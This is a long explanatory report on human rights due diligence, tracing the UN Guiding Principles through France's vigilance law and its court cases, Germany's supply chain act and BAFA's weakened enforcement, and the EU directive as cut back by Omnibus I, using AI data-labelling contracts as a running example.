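# From the UN Guiding Principles to mandatory due diligence laws: France, Germany and the EU, and their reach over AI companies

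## The UN Guiding Principles and what a law has to add

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies the harm it does to people, acts on it, tracks the results and reports on them. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not legally binding on companies, but three laws have since made versions of due diligence compulsory: France's Duty of Vigilance Law of 2017 (the French law), Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021 (the German act) and the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 (the EU directive), which the EU cut back in February 2026.

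### Where the principles came from

The UN had first considered a much stronger text, the draft Norms on Transnational Corporations, written by an expert body under its Commission on Human Rights. The Norms would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept when they ratify human rights treaties. Business and advocacy groups fought over the draft, few governments supported it, and the Commission declined to act on it. In 2005 the Commission instead created the post of Special Representative on human rights and business, which went to the political scientist John Ruggie.

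The first mandate lasted only two years and was mainly to "identify and clarify" existing standards. Ruggie (2011) recounted in his final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, that after three years of research he made only one recommendation, a three-part framework. The Human Rights Council (the Commission's successor) welcomed it unanimously in 2008. The principles turn that framework into practical instructions. By January 2011 Ruggie's team had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested the due diligence provisions internally. The Council endorsed the text on 16 June 2011.

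The first part concerns states, which have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. The second gives companies a responsibility to respect human rights. The third concerns remedy, meaning that people who suffer harm need a way to have it put right, in or out of court. States have a "duty" because they have ratified treaties, while the "responsibility" of companies rests on what Ruggie called "the basic expectation society has of business". The Guiding Principles expressly create no new obligations in international law, and legal liability remains a matter for national law.

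Still, the principles leave room for legislation. The commentary on the state's duty in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) recommends a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. It also says that international law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them from doing so.

### Due diligence, step by step

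An AI company might pay a contractor abroad to label text, some of it violent, so that a model can learn to recognise such material. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI faced criticism in 2023 after reports that low-wage workers in Kenya had processed violent and psychologically harmful text for ChatGPT.

Under Principle 17, human rights due diligence is about risks to people, so a company that looks only at its own legal or reputational exposure has not done it. Due diligence should start early, while the terms of the contract can still be negotiated, and continue as conditions change.

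The work then has four steps. Under Principle 18 the company finds out who could get hurt and how. For the labelling contract, it looks at pay, hours and the effect of reading violent text all day, and asks the labellers themselves, in a language they speak. If it cannot reach them, it should consult credible substitutes such as local human rights defenders. Under Principle 19 it acts on what it finds, puts somebody with authority in charge and provides a budget. It might, for example, rewrite the contract to cap daily exposure and pay for counselling. Under Principle 20 it checks whether these measures work, using indicators and feedback from the workers. Under Principle 21 it tells outsiders enough to judge whether its response is adequate, in a formal report if the risks are severe.

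In 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance sets out much the same process for companies that develop or use AI, and it is also voluntary.

How much a company has to do at the second step depends on its part in the harm. The UN Guiding Principles distinguish three cases.

| The company's part in the harm | In the labelling example | What it should do | Should it help repair the harm? |
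|---|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Its own employees label the text without breaks or support and fall ill | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributes to it | It sets deadlines that the contractor can meet only by overworking people | Stop its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Yes |
| Is directly linked to it | The contractor underpays its workers, in breach of a fairly priced contract | Use its leverage or build some; failing that, consider leaving | No, though it may choose to |

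Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company without leverage can try to gain it, for instance by joining with the contractor's other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after weighing how leaving would affect people, since the labellers could lose their income. A company that stays because it has no reasonable alternative supplier should, according to the UN commentary, "be prepared to accept any consequences" of the connection.

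Most of the difficulty lies in distinguishing companies that contribute to a harm from those only directly linked to it, because the responsibility to repair the harm does not extend to the second group. For example, it is unclear how tight a deadline must be before the customer shares the blame for the overwork. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017) proposed working definitions but warned that the UN text was never meant to create or define legal liability. A legislature that copies the three terms into a statute is therefore asking judges to decide liability using terms that Ruggie did not design for that purpose.

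A company with thousands of suppliers cannot deal with everything at once, so under Principle 24 it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The cost to the company does not count. Lasting psychological injury to labellers would come before a week's delay in their wages, but the company should address the wages eventually. That the rule does not exempt the less severe harms mattered in a French judgment of March 2026 against the cosmetics group Yves Rocher. The court refused to let the company leave its subsidiaries out of its risk analysis in the name of prioritising, as Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen explain in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*.

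### Why governments moved to law

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed. It housed five garment factories producing for international brands. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Rana Plaza 10 Years On* puts the toll at about 1,134 dead and 2,500 injured. According to *EU law to end deathtrap factories can't be just a box-ticking exercise* (Saller, O'Connor and Zeldenrust, 2021), workers had seen large cracks in the walls, and the factory owners had threatened to withhold their pay if they stayed away. Activists had to dig through the rubble for clothing labels to find out which companies had been buying there. They found 29 Western brands.

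The UN Guiding Principles were almost two years old by then. Under them, a brand that sourced from the building was at least directly linked to the harm there and should have been looking for such dangers. But nobody could force it to look, and the families had little legal basis to sue afterwards. They received money through an arrangement negotiated by brands, unions, employers and the government, but the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Ten years since Rana Plaza* calls the amounts very low in real terms. Ten years after the collapse, four compensation cases were still pending in Bangladesh's High Court, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Bangladesh labour rights orgs and trade unions mark the tenth anniversary*.

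The French legislators Le Roux, Potier and colleagues (2015) cited both the UN Guiding Principles and Rana Plaza in *Proposition de loi relative au devoir de vigilance des sociétés mères*, the bill behind the French law. They objected that existing law treats every company in a group as a separate person. If a European group's subsidiary outside Europe violates human rights, they wrote, victims cannot hold the parent liable or bring it before a French or European judge, even where the parent's own decisions led to the damage. This was slightly overstated, since the same bill cites the *Erika* oil-spill case, in which France's highest court upheld a parent company's guilt in 2012 because it had voluntarily taken on the checking of ships. But that route is open only when a company has volunteered for such a task, so it offers little help to garment workers.

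The idea for the French law came before the Rana Plaza disaster. Potier, who steered the bill through parliament, traces it to a list of proposals for the 2012 presidential election and says the disaster sped up the law.

Germany took a different route to legislation, first measuring whether companies carried out due diligence voluntarily. In December 2016 the federal cabinet adopted a National Action Plan that asked companies to do so and set a target for at least half of companies based in Germany with more than 500 employees to have built due diligence into their operations by 2020. The governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if voluntary effort fell short. A consortium led by the audit firm EY then interviewed 30 companies in 2018 and surveyed random samples of companies in 2019 and 2020.

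The decisive round was in 2020, when 13 to 17 percent of companies met the standard, according to the Federal Foreign Office's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring* (2020). Another 10 to 12 percent were "on the right track". The 2019 figure had been slightly higher, at 17 to 19 percent, a difference the survey team attributed to better data and weighting. About half of the companies had no human rights risk analysis on which to base any measures. In a further breakdown, which the team did not regard as representative, the group covering electronics, telecommunications and digital companies was well below average.

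To pass this strict test, a company needed all five elements in adequate form or a reasonable explanation for any gap, according to the Federal Foreign Office's *Monitoring the National Action Plan for Business and Human Rights (NAP)* (2020). The elements were a policy statement, a risk analysis, measures with a check on their effect, reporting and a complaints channel. Even adding every company "on the right track" brings the total to under 30 percent, still short of the target. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Largest German companies fall short on human rights ahead of Government deadline* reports that 18 of the 20 biggest companies by turnover failed to disclose fully how they managed human rights risks.

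### The case for binding law, and the case against

Much of the argument for compulsion is based on the German figures. The government asked companies to act voluntarily and set a generous target, which it missed by a wide margin. The rest of the argument is that victims have no claim when a company ignores a voluntary standard. Le Roux and colleagues also argued on commercial grounds that companies that tolerate abuse abroad undercut those that don't, especially small domestic firms. Several companies in the German survey wanted international regulation so that the same requirements would apply across borders.

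One objection is that a law will produce paperwork. People who favour legislation worry about this too, and Saller and colleagues warned against box-ticking while campaigning for an EU law. The German survey lends some support to their warning, because it counted procedures and could not show that the companies that passed hurt fewer people than those that failed. A statute demanding the same procedures may achieve little beyond getting companies to adopt them.

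Cost is a second objection. Companies named the complexity of their value chains more often than any other obstacle, and mapping a complex chain takes staff and money even if it turns up no abuse.

A law could also encourage companies to leave poor countries. If a risky supplier can bring a fine or a lawsuit, leaving may be cheaper than improving conditions, and the workers the law is meant to protect would lose their jobs. This incentive is plausible, but we can't infer from it how many companies would leave. The caution about leaving in Principle 19 is meant to address this problem, and a statute can include it or leave it out.

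### Five questions for a statute

Much therefore depends on drafting. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2020), published an issues paper on the choices and trade-offs facing legislators. The main ones can be grouped into five questions, which the UN Guiding Principles could leave open because they carry no penalties.

1. Which companies? The principles apply to every business of any size, which Ruggie reckoned at 80,000 transnational enterprises and countless millions of national ones. A statute with sanctions usually needs a threshold, and size is an imperfect guide to harm. Some French companies whose clothes lay in the rubble of Rana Plaza are too small for the French law, as two officers of the campaign group Sherpa point out in Cambridge University Press' *10 years on from Rana Plaza*.

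2. Which harms? The principles take in all internationally recognised human rights. States wrote those treaties for themselves, and a judge or regulator needs to know which of their provisions a company can breach, and whether environmental damage counts as well.

3. How far along the chain? Upstream is what goes into making a product or service, such as the labelling contract. Downstream is what happens after it leaves the company, including what customers do with it. The principles cover both directions, with no fixed number of tiers. A statute can stop at the direct supplier, or at the point of sale.

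4. What conduct? A law might require a company to publish a plan, to carry out a good one, or to prevent the harm itself. It also has to settle whether careful due diligence is a defence. In the United Nations commentary it helps a company to show that it took every reasonable step, but does not automatically absolve it.

5. Who enforces the duty, and with what remedy? Under the principles states must provide access to effective remedy and should lower barriers such as the cost of suing. The choice of enforcer is theirs. A regulator can inspect and fine, which puts no money in a victim's hands. Civil liability, the duty to pay damages to people harmed, does that, but only for those who can bring a lawsuit and prove that the company's failure caused their injury. Sherpa wanted the French law to presume fault and make the company disprove it, and did not get its way.

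## France's duty of vigilance: a published plan, tested in court

The French law is enforced through lawsuits, and no regulator checks the plans. If a company's plan is poor, a union or a campaign group can ask a court to order a better one, and people who suffer harm because of the company's failings can claim damages. No court ordered a company to improve its plan until December 2023, and none awarded damages until March 2026.

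### What the law requires

The law covers companies with their seat in France that have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide at the end of two consecutive financial years. Employees of direct and indirect subsidiaries count. Each company must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out.

The plan has to address serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, to health and safety, and to the environment. It must look at the company itself, the companies it controls, and any subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an "established commercial relationship". Customers are not on that list, an omission that became the central issue in the TotalEnergies climate case. The plan has five compulsory parts, as quoted in the Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026):

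1. a risk map, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers in the light of that map
3. suitable action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm
4. a channel for raising alerts, which the company must draw up together with its representative unions
5. a system for monitoring the measures and judging whether they work.

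Anyone who thinks a company is breaching its duty must first send it a formal notice, and the company then has three months to comply. If it does not, any person with a legitimate interest can ask the court for an injunction, and the judge can add a daily penalty for delay. Damages require a separate claim, in which the claimant must prove a breach of the duty, a harm and a causal link between them. The company then pays for the harm that compliance would have avoided.

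French lawyers call this kind of duty an obligation of means. The company must take reasonable care, but it does not guarantee the result. A company that mapped the risk and took sensible steps against it has not broken the law if a contractor still mistreats the people who label its data. A plan can also be unlawful before anybody gets hurt.

Parliament had also wanted fines of up to €10 million, or €30 million where the breach had led to damage. The Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law, struck out the fines on 23 March 2017 but left the rest of the mechanism in place. A punishment needs a clearly defined offence, and the Council found terms such as "human rights" and "fundamental freedoms" too broad to define one.

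The Council also commented on civil liability, in a passage quoted in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), the Yves Rocher judgment. It read the bill as applying ordinary French law, so that a company is liable only if there is a "direct" causal link between its own breach and the damage. The bill did not make companies liable for other people's wrongs, though it could cover damage suffered abroad. Removing the fines did not clarify the bill's broad terms, so the civil courts had to interpret them, and they were slow to do so.

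### Years of procedure

The first lawsuit under the law, in 2019, concerned TotalEnergies' Tilenga oil project in Uganda and the pipeline meant to carry the oil to the Tanzanian coast. French and Ugandan campaign groups argued that the company's plan did not adequately address the environmental risks or the people the project would displace. The parties spent two years disputing whether a commercial or a civil court should hear the case. In February 2023 a Paris judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the plan was adequate. The judge held that the claimants' demands had changed too much since their formal notice, and that a judge in fast-track proceedings had no power to examine the plan closely.

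A second case against TotalEnergies, over climate change, took even longer. The claimants sent their formal notice in June 2019 and sued in Nanterre, outside Paris, in January 2020. In December 2021 Parliament gave the Paris court exclusive jurisdiction over vigilance cases, which moved the case there. The company then objected to the formal notice and to the claimants' right to sue, and in July 2023 a pre-trial judge dismissed almost the entire case.

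The Paris Court of Appeal reversed much of that on 18 June 2024. It let four associations and the City of Paris continue, but excluded the other towns and regional bodies for lack of standing. The same day, it allowed a case to proceed against the electricity company EDF over a wind farm in Mexico, and rejected one against a former Suez company over drinking water in Chile. A court ruled on the content of TotalEnergies' plan in June 2026, almost six and a half years after the summons.

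### La Poste: what counts as a plan

La Poste, the French postal group, has about 232,700 staff and uses subcontractors. The union federation Sud PTT sued it in December 2021 and won two years later, in the first ruling on what a vigilance plan must contain. La Poste appealed, and the Cour d'appel de Paris ruled against it in *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025). The court examined four of the plan's five parts and found all four defective.

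The main problem was the risk map. La Poste had listed its risks in general terms, without stating how severe each one was, and concluded that most were minor or under control. It reached that conclusion after subtracting the effect of its existing safeguards, so readers could not tell which risks were large to begin with. The map included child labour and forced labour but not undeclared work, which the evidence in the case showed was a pressing risk.

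The checks on subcontractors were weaker as a result. La Poste used an online questionnaire, then a review of documents, then site audits, but because the risks had not been ranked, the judges could not accept that this process met the law. For example, one of the controls checked drivers' licences and alcohol levels, although the risk map had nothing specific on road safety.

The monitoring report contained many figures on sick leave, women in management and electric vehicles, but hardly anything on whether the vigilance measures had worked. La Poste had shown the unions slides about an alert channel that already existed. The judges held that the law requires the company to exchange information and proposals with the unions before it designs the channel.

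In 2023, the court ordered La Poste to correct all four parts but refused several of the union's other requests. It declined to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers and subcontractors, or to dictate particular measures against undeclared work, illegal subcontracting and harassment. It also declined to order the company to end its contracts with subcontractors that used undeclared labour, or to add a daily penalty. The union did not challenge these refusals, so the appeal judges never ruled on them.

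Critics of due diligence laws could fairly say that the union spent more than three years winning only a better document. The disputed plan dated from March 2022, and La Poste replaces its plan regularly. Still, a company that has to rank undeclared work among its worst risks will find it awkward to do nothing about it. If someone is later harmed, a gap in the risk map can also support a claim for damages, as Yves Rocher found.

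### Yves Rocher: damages for a gap in the map

In 2012 the Yves Rocher group bought 51 percent of two Turkish companies that made and sold Flormar cosmetics, and left the founder's two sons to run them. In January 2018 the union Petrol-İş began recruiting at the factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. By April it had signed up 157 of the 379 workers. The subsidiary contested the union's status in court. It also fired 132 union members between March and September, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). Turkish labour inspectors described this as "union oppression".

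The French parent sent in auditors in July 2018 and tightened its control of the subsidiaries. A settlement in March 2019 covered 126 of the dismissed workers. The union, the campaign groups Sherpa and ActionAid France, and eventually 81 former workers still sued the parent in Paris. They dropped their request for an injunction after the French group sold the Turkish business in 2024, but the sale did not end the claim for damages.

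#### Why French law applied

The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs this kind of cross-border claim. Courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, in this case Turkey, and the company argued that the workers had missed a two-year time limit under Turkish law. But the regulation has an exception for "overriding mandatory provisions", which are rules that a state considers so important to its public interests that its courts apply them whatever law would otherwise govern.

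Yves Rocher replied that the damages article only refers to the ordinary French rules on fault, and that these are not overriding. The court gave more weight to what Parliament had been trying to achieve. Potier had written in his 2015 report on the bill that judges would have everything they needed to treat it as overriding. A right to damages would also do little for victims abroad if foreign law could displace it. The court found support in the EU directive too, although France had not yet transposed it.

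So the French limit of five years applied. The court counted the five years from June 2020, when Yves Rocher first made its 2017 and 2018 plans public, because the workers could not have checked the plans before then. Five claimants who had joined the case more than five years after losing their jobs were therefore still in time.

#### Who received money

The 2019 settlement removed far more claimants. Of the 81 workers, 72 had accepted it, and the court held that they had given up any claim for the same harm. These workers objected that the parent company had not signed the agreement, but under French law someone who did not sign an agreement can still rely on a claimant's waiver in it.

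Six of the remaining nine received compensation of €8,000 each. Bright and colleagues break this down as €5,000 for the violation of their freedom of association and €3,000 for the loss of their jobs. The men had asked for €45,000 and the women for €70,000. Claims about health and safety and about discrimination against women failed for lack of objective evidence. The union received €40,000, and the campaign groups received the symbolic euro they had asked for.

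These are small sums for a multinational. If the other 72 had won the same amount, the total would have risen by €576,000, so the settlement protected the parent as well as the subsidiary that signed it.

#### Where the fault lay

The court faulted the parent for its 2017 and 2018 plans, not for the dismissals themselves. The plans mapped the risks at suppliers but left out the group's own subsidiaries. The company said it had started where it had the least visibility and meant to add its own operations later, but the court held that a company has to look at all of its activities before it can rank their risks. Neither a code of conduct sent to the Turkish staff in 2017 nor the corrective steps taken after the dismissals had begun made up for the omission.

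#### Whether a better plan would have saved the jobs

Causation was harder to establish. Local managers had fired the workers and, according to the company, hidden what they were doing. Yves Rocher argued that a proper plan could at most have improved the odds of preventing the dismissals. French law treats this as a lost chance and compensates it proportionally, so if a proper plan would have had a 30 percent chance of saving a job, the worker would get 30 percent of the loss. The company added that the claimants had given no basis for estimating that chance.

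The court rejected this and awarded compensation for the harm itself. Its reasoning had two parts:

- Yves Rocher knew enough to see the danger. An audit before the 2012 purchase had noted that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions, and international bodies had documented restrictions on union rights in the country.
- It was able to act, as it showed by stepping in during 2018. In the summary published as the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), the court concluded that taking the risk into account would have prevented the harm to workers dismissed up to 2019.

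Bright and colleagues report that legal scholars have criticised both steps. They argue that if failing to identify a serious risk is enough to show that the harm was avoidable, a defective plan nearly creates a presumption of causation. Parliament had declined to reverse the burden of proof, and the Constitutional Council had insisted on a direct causal link. The critics also object to using a company's response after the event as proof of what it could have done before.

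The dates give some support to the second objection. Two of the workers whose cases the court examined lost their jobs on 9 and 12 April 2019, nine months after the audit began and a month after the settlement. By then the parent company knew about the problem and had intervened, but the dismissals continued. It may not have tried hard enough, but it is doubtful that an entry in a risk map a year or two earlier would certainly have saved every job. A percentage award for a lost chance might have fitted the evidence better.

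The reasoning may also be hard to extend to suppliers. Yves Rocher owned most of the Turkish business and could reorganise its management. A customer that accounts for a small share of a factory's orders has much less power over it, so a court would need other evidence that a better plan would have changed anything.

The judgment was open to appeal when it came out, as Gibson Dunn's *France Duty of Vigilance* (2026) noted. Bright and colleagues mention no appeal in their August 2026 analysis, but that does not confirm the ruling is final.

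### TotalEnergies: harm from what customers do

The climate case raised the question of how far downstream the law goes. Companies usually sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three groups. Scope 1 comes from their own equipment and Scope 2 from the electricity they buy. Scope 3 is everything else, including what customers emit when they use the product, and it makes up most of an oil company's total. TotalEnergies reported 34 million tonnes for Scopes 1 and 2 in 2024 and 342 million for Scope 3, but its vigilance plan dealt only with Scopes 1 and 2.

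The company argued that climate change, as a global problem, falls outside the law, and that in any case the company does not control its customers. The second argument has some support in the law's text, which does not mention customers.

On the first point, the Paris court held that "environment" includes the climate. It relied on the parliamentary debates, in which Potier linked the bill to the 2015 Paris climate conference, and on the international standards behind the law. It also treated climate change as a serious threat to human rights, which the law protects separately from the environment.

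The law does not mention customers, so the court relied on the company's own activities. The plan must cover harm "resulting from" those activities, and oil that a company extracts and sells will inevitably be burned, whoever burns it. The judges cited the UK Supreme Court's 2024 *Finch* ruling, which applied the same reasoning to an oil project in Surrey. They added that TotalEnergies influences these emissions through its choice of investments and energy mix, as the company acknowledges in its own reports.

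The ruling depends on the near certainty that buyers will burn the fuel, so it is narrower than one that added customers to the statutory list. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that it could extend to any company whose customers produce significant emissions with its products. It would be harder to apply to a product with many possible uses, such as an AI model, because a particular harm is seldom inevitable.

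The court gave TotalEnergies six months from formal service of the judgment to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them. It set no daily penalty. The claimants had asked for more, including an end to new oil and gas fields and a 37 percent cut in oil production, or in the related emissions, by 2030. The judges held that they could not impose specific measures or set a target because Parliament had left that choice to the company. TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed this part of the ruling the same day.

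However, the judges can still review whether the measures in a plan are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks on the map. It is unclear how they can do this without some idea of how much reduction is enough. TotalEnergies expects its Scope 3 emissions to rise to about 400 million tonnes by 2030. If it maps the risk accurately and keeps that forecast, the court will have to decide whether a plan for higher emissions can count as a plan to reduce the risk. Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, expects the main dispute to come in this second round. The next procedural hearing is on 21 January 2027.

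TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July 2026. According to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026), the company maintains that the law does not apply to consumers' use of its products. The order is provisionally enforceable, so the company must comply with it during the appeal.

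## Germany and the EU: duties checked by a regulator, and how they were cut back

In Germany, a regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), enforces the act. BAFA can inspect companies, order them to fix problems and fine them, but the act gives people who suffer harm no new right to damages. The EU directive originally required both a regulator in every member state and a common rule on damages. Since 2025, the German economics ministry has limited BAFA's enforcement, and the EU has dropped its common rule on damages.

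### What the German act requires

The act applied from January 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from January 2024 to those with at least 1,000. They must analyse their risks every year, take steps to prevent and end violations, run a complaints channel, keep records and send BAFA an annual report.

A company must routinely check its own business and its direct suppliers, but it has to check indirect suppliers only when it has "substantiated knowledge", meaning concrete signs of a possible violation there. Suppose an AI company hires a contractor to label data, and the contractor passes the work to a second firm. The AI company must include the contractor in its annual risk analysis, but it has to examine the second firm only if, for example, a press report or a complaint points to abuse there. This keeps the work manageable, but a company that doesn't look is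 less likely to find the signs that would oblige it to act. The complaints channel partly makes up for this, because workers at indirect suppliers can use it too.

Fines can reach €8 million. A company with an annual turnover above €400 million can be fined up to 2 percent of that turnover if it fails to remedy a violation. A breach of the act does not in itself entitle anyone to damages, but victims can still sue under ordinary law.

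### What BAFA has done

In 2024 BAFA carried out 851 inspections on its own initiative and received 290 complaints. It rated most of the companies good or very good. The figures for the following period come from *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), the federal government's answers to 30 questions from the Green party.

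BAFA estimated that in 2025 it could carry out about 1,100 risk-based checks, which need no complaint or tip-off, but it opened 308. For January to May 2026 the government listed no new risk-based checks and 13 checks prompted by specific information. In those five months BAFA also completed 164 risk-based checks that it had opened earlier, and found a violation in 14 of them. The checks BAFA had opened since November 2024 concentrated on whether companies analysed their risks regularly and had a policy statement. The small number of violations could mean that most companies comply, but such checks reveal little about conditions at suppliers.

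People whose rights a company has violated can also apply to BAFA, which must then look into the matter. Between 1 January and 25 June 2026, BAFA received 137 such applications and began 85 inspections. It completed three in the same period, giving official advice in one case, rejecting one application as unfounded and discontinuing one inspection. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, an earlier study by the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, found that complainants obtained hardly any effective remedy.

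Many workers never apply. Companies do not have to disclose whom they buy from, and BAFA publishes no list of the companies the act covers. Members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, pointed out in a question to the government that workers therefore often don't know which German company they are producing for, or whether the act applies to it.

BAFA closed 11 fine proceedings in the first nine months of 2025 and three in the following eight months. Proceedings can close without a fine, and the government did not say how many fines BAFA imposed.

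### How the government held the regulator back

On 3 September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to lighten the act. It would abolish the annual report, retroactively to January 2023, and nine of the thirteen offences for which BAFA can fine a company, according to WPK's *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, a notice from the German chamber of public accountants. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the four that would remain:

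- failing to take preventive measures
- failing to take remedial measures
- failing to draw up or carry out a plan to remedy a risk
- failing to set up or run a complaints procedure.

The other duties would stay in force. A company that never analysed its risks would still be breaking the law, but BAFA could no longer fine it for that. In the Yves Rocher case, a French court awarded damages for a gap in the risk analysis.

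On 26 September 2025, the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to limit fines to serious allegations. It also told BAFA to drop pending proceedings over any offence that the bill would abolish. In effect, BAFA began to apply the bill before parliament had passed it. The government said that a normal legislative process takes a long time and could leave companies in legal uncertainty.

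BAFA also lost most of its staff for this work. In August 2026 the broadcaster ZDF reported, in ZDFheute's *Reiche und die Lieferketten*, that the supply chain department had 101 planned posts, 83 of them filled, but that only 38 people were working on supply chain control. Two months earlier BAFA had temporarily moved 43 of the department's employees to other tasks, 19 of them to electric-car subsidies. The government described this as BAFA's own decision, but ZDF had seen an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff elsewhere. The government maintains that BAFA fully meets its legal duties, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures, since by July BAFA still had no agreed inspection plan for 2026. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law, told ZDF that understaffing becomes a rule-of-law problem once the state can no longer ensure that a law is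 enforced.

Companies seem to have responded to the prospect of weaker duties. Germanwatch, an environmental and development group, interviewed 21 experts from unions, associations, companies and campaign groups for *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026). Those involved in applying the act agreed that years of talk about weakening it had slowed the work considerably. Some companies had cut posts again or paused measures in their supply chains. Germanwatch supports the act and the sample is small, but companies would be unlikely to keep spending at the same rate on duties they expected to disappear.

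### The EU directive as adopted in 2024

Each member state has to pass national laws to put an EU directive into effect, a process called transposition. The 2024 directive follows the steps of the UN Guiding Principles fairly closely, including a company's responsibility to help repair harm it has caused. It covers environmental damage as well as harm to people, and requires a complaints procedure.

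The directive requires companies to look for risks across their whole "chain of activities", the business partners that it covers, and to investigate wherever the danger is greatest. Under the German act, the risk analysis normally stops at direct suppliers. The directive's 2024 version also required companies to plan how to bring their business into line with the Paris climate agreement. Under its Article 29(1), a company that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm had to compensate the victims for the resulting damage.

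No company had to comply with that version. In February 2025, seven months after it entered into force, the European Commission proposed cutting it back. Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, reached a deal on 9 December 2025 and completed it on 24 February 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) reports.

### What Omnibus I changed

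The result is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), or Omnibus I.

| | 2024 version | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover worldwide | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU; the number of employees does not matter |
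| Finding risks | Map operations and partners, then examine the riskiest areas in depth | Scope general areas using only reasonably available information, then examine the riskiest in depth |
| Asking partners for information | No special limit for smaller partners | Only if necessary; from partners with fewer than 5,000 employees, only if the company cannot reasonably get it elsewhere |
| Partners who do not end a harm | Suspend the relationship and, if the harm is severe, end it as a last resort | Suspend as a last resort; no duty to end it |
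| Checking whether measures work | At least every year | At least every five years, and when there is reason to think they no longer work |
| Climate plan | Compulsory | No longer required |
| Fines | Each state's maximum had to be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | Maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Damages | Common EU rule in Article 29(1) | National law decides |
| Transposition | By July 2026, later postponed to July 2027 | By 26 July 2028 |
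| Application | In stages, starting in July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 for all companies; annual statements for financial years from 2030 |

The higher thresholds removed about 70 percent of the companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It cites a count by the research group SOMO, which found that 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups are still covered, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU.

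The companies still covered first identify the general areas of their business where harm is most likely and most severe. They should use what they already know or can reasonably find out, which will normally rule out sending questionnaires to suppliers at this stage. They then look closely at those areas only. If several are equally risky, they may begin with the ones that involve direct business partners. A company that does this properly and still misses an abuse faces no penalty under the directive.

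Lawmakers limited questionnaires to stop a "trickle-down effect", in which a small supplier with twenty large customers could receive twenty long forms. But a company that starts from available information will mostly find abuses that somebody has already documented, and could easily overlook a workshop that no journalist or union has visited.

The new rule on suspension carries less risk for workers. Before suspending a partner, a company must consider whether doing so would cause manifestly more harm than the abuse. If it would, the company need not suspend. Either way, it must keep the decision under review. This is close to the UN principles' advice on leaving a supplier.

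### The dispute over the cuts

Business groups object mainly to the cost of the rules. Omnibus I quotes a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". In Germany, 17 trade associations asked parliament to suspend the national act. Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg* reports that they expected no noticeable relief from the government's bill because the due diligence and documentation duties would remain. If parliament did not suspend the act, they wanted it to apply only to companies as large as those under the EU directive, so that German firms would not have duties that their competitors don't have.

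It isn't clear how widely individual companies share this view. According to the development ministry's fact sheet *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (BMZ, 2025), only 8 percent of companies see a need to reduce the duties. But the ministry is arguing for the act in this fact sheet, and companies may express more public-spirited views in a survey than they do to their lobbyists.

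The US government and the US Chamber of Commerce also objected on grounds of sovereignty, complaining that the EU was regulating how American companies behave outside Europe. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU promised to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade, and to propose changes to its rules on civil liability and climate. Two months later, the US and Qatari energy ministers warned EU leaders that the directive could endanger Europe's gas supply. The final text removed the common liability rule and the climate plans. American pressure may have helped, but the Commission had already proposed dropping the liability rule in February 2025. The sovereignty objection did not succeed, because large American companies with enough sales in the EU still have to comply.

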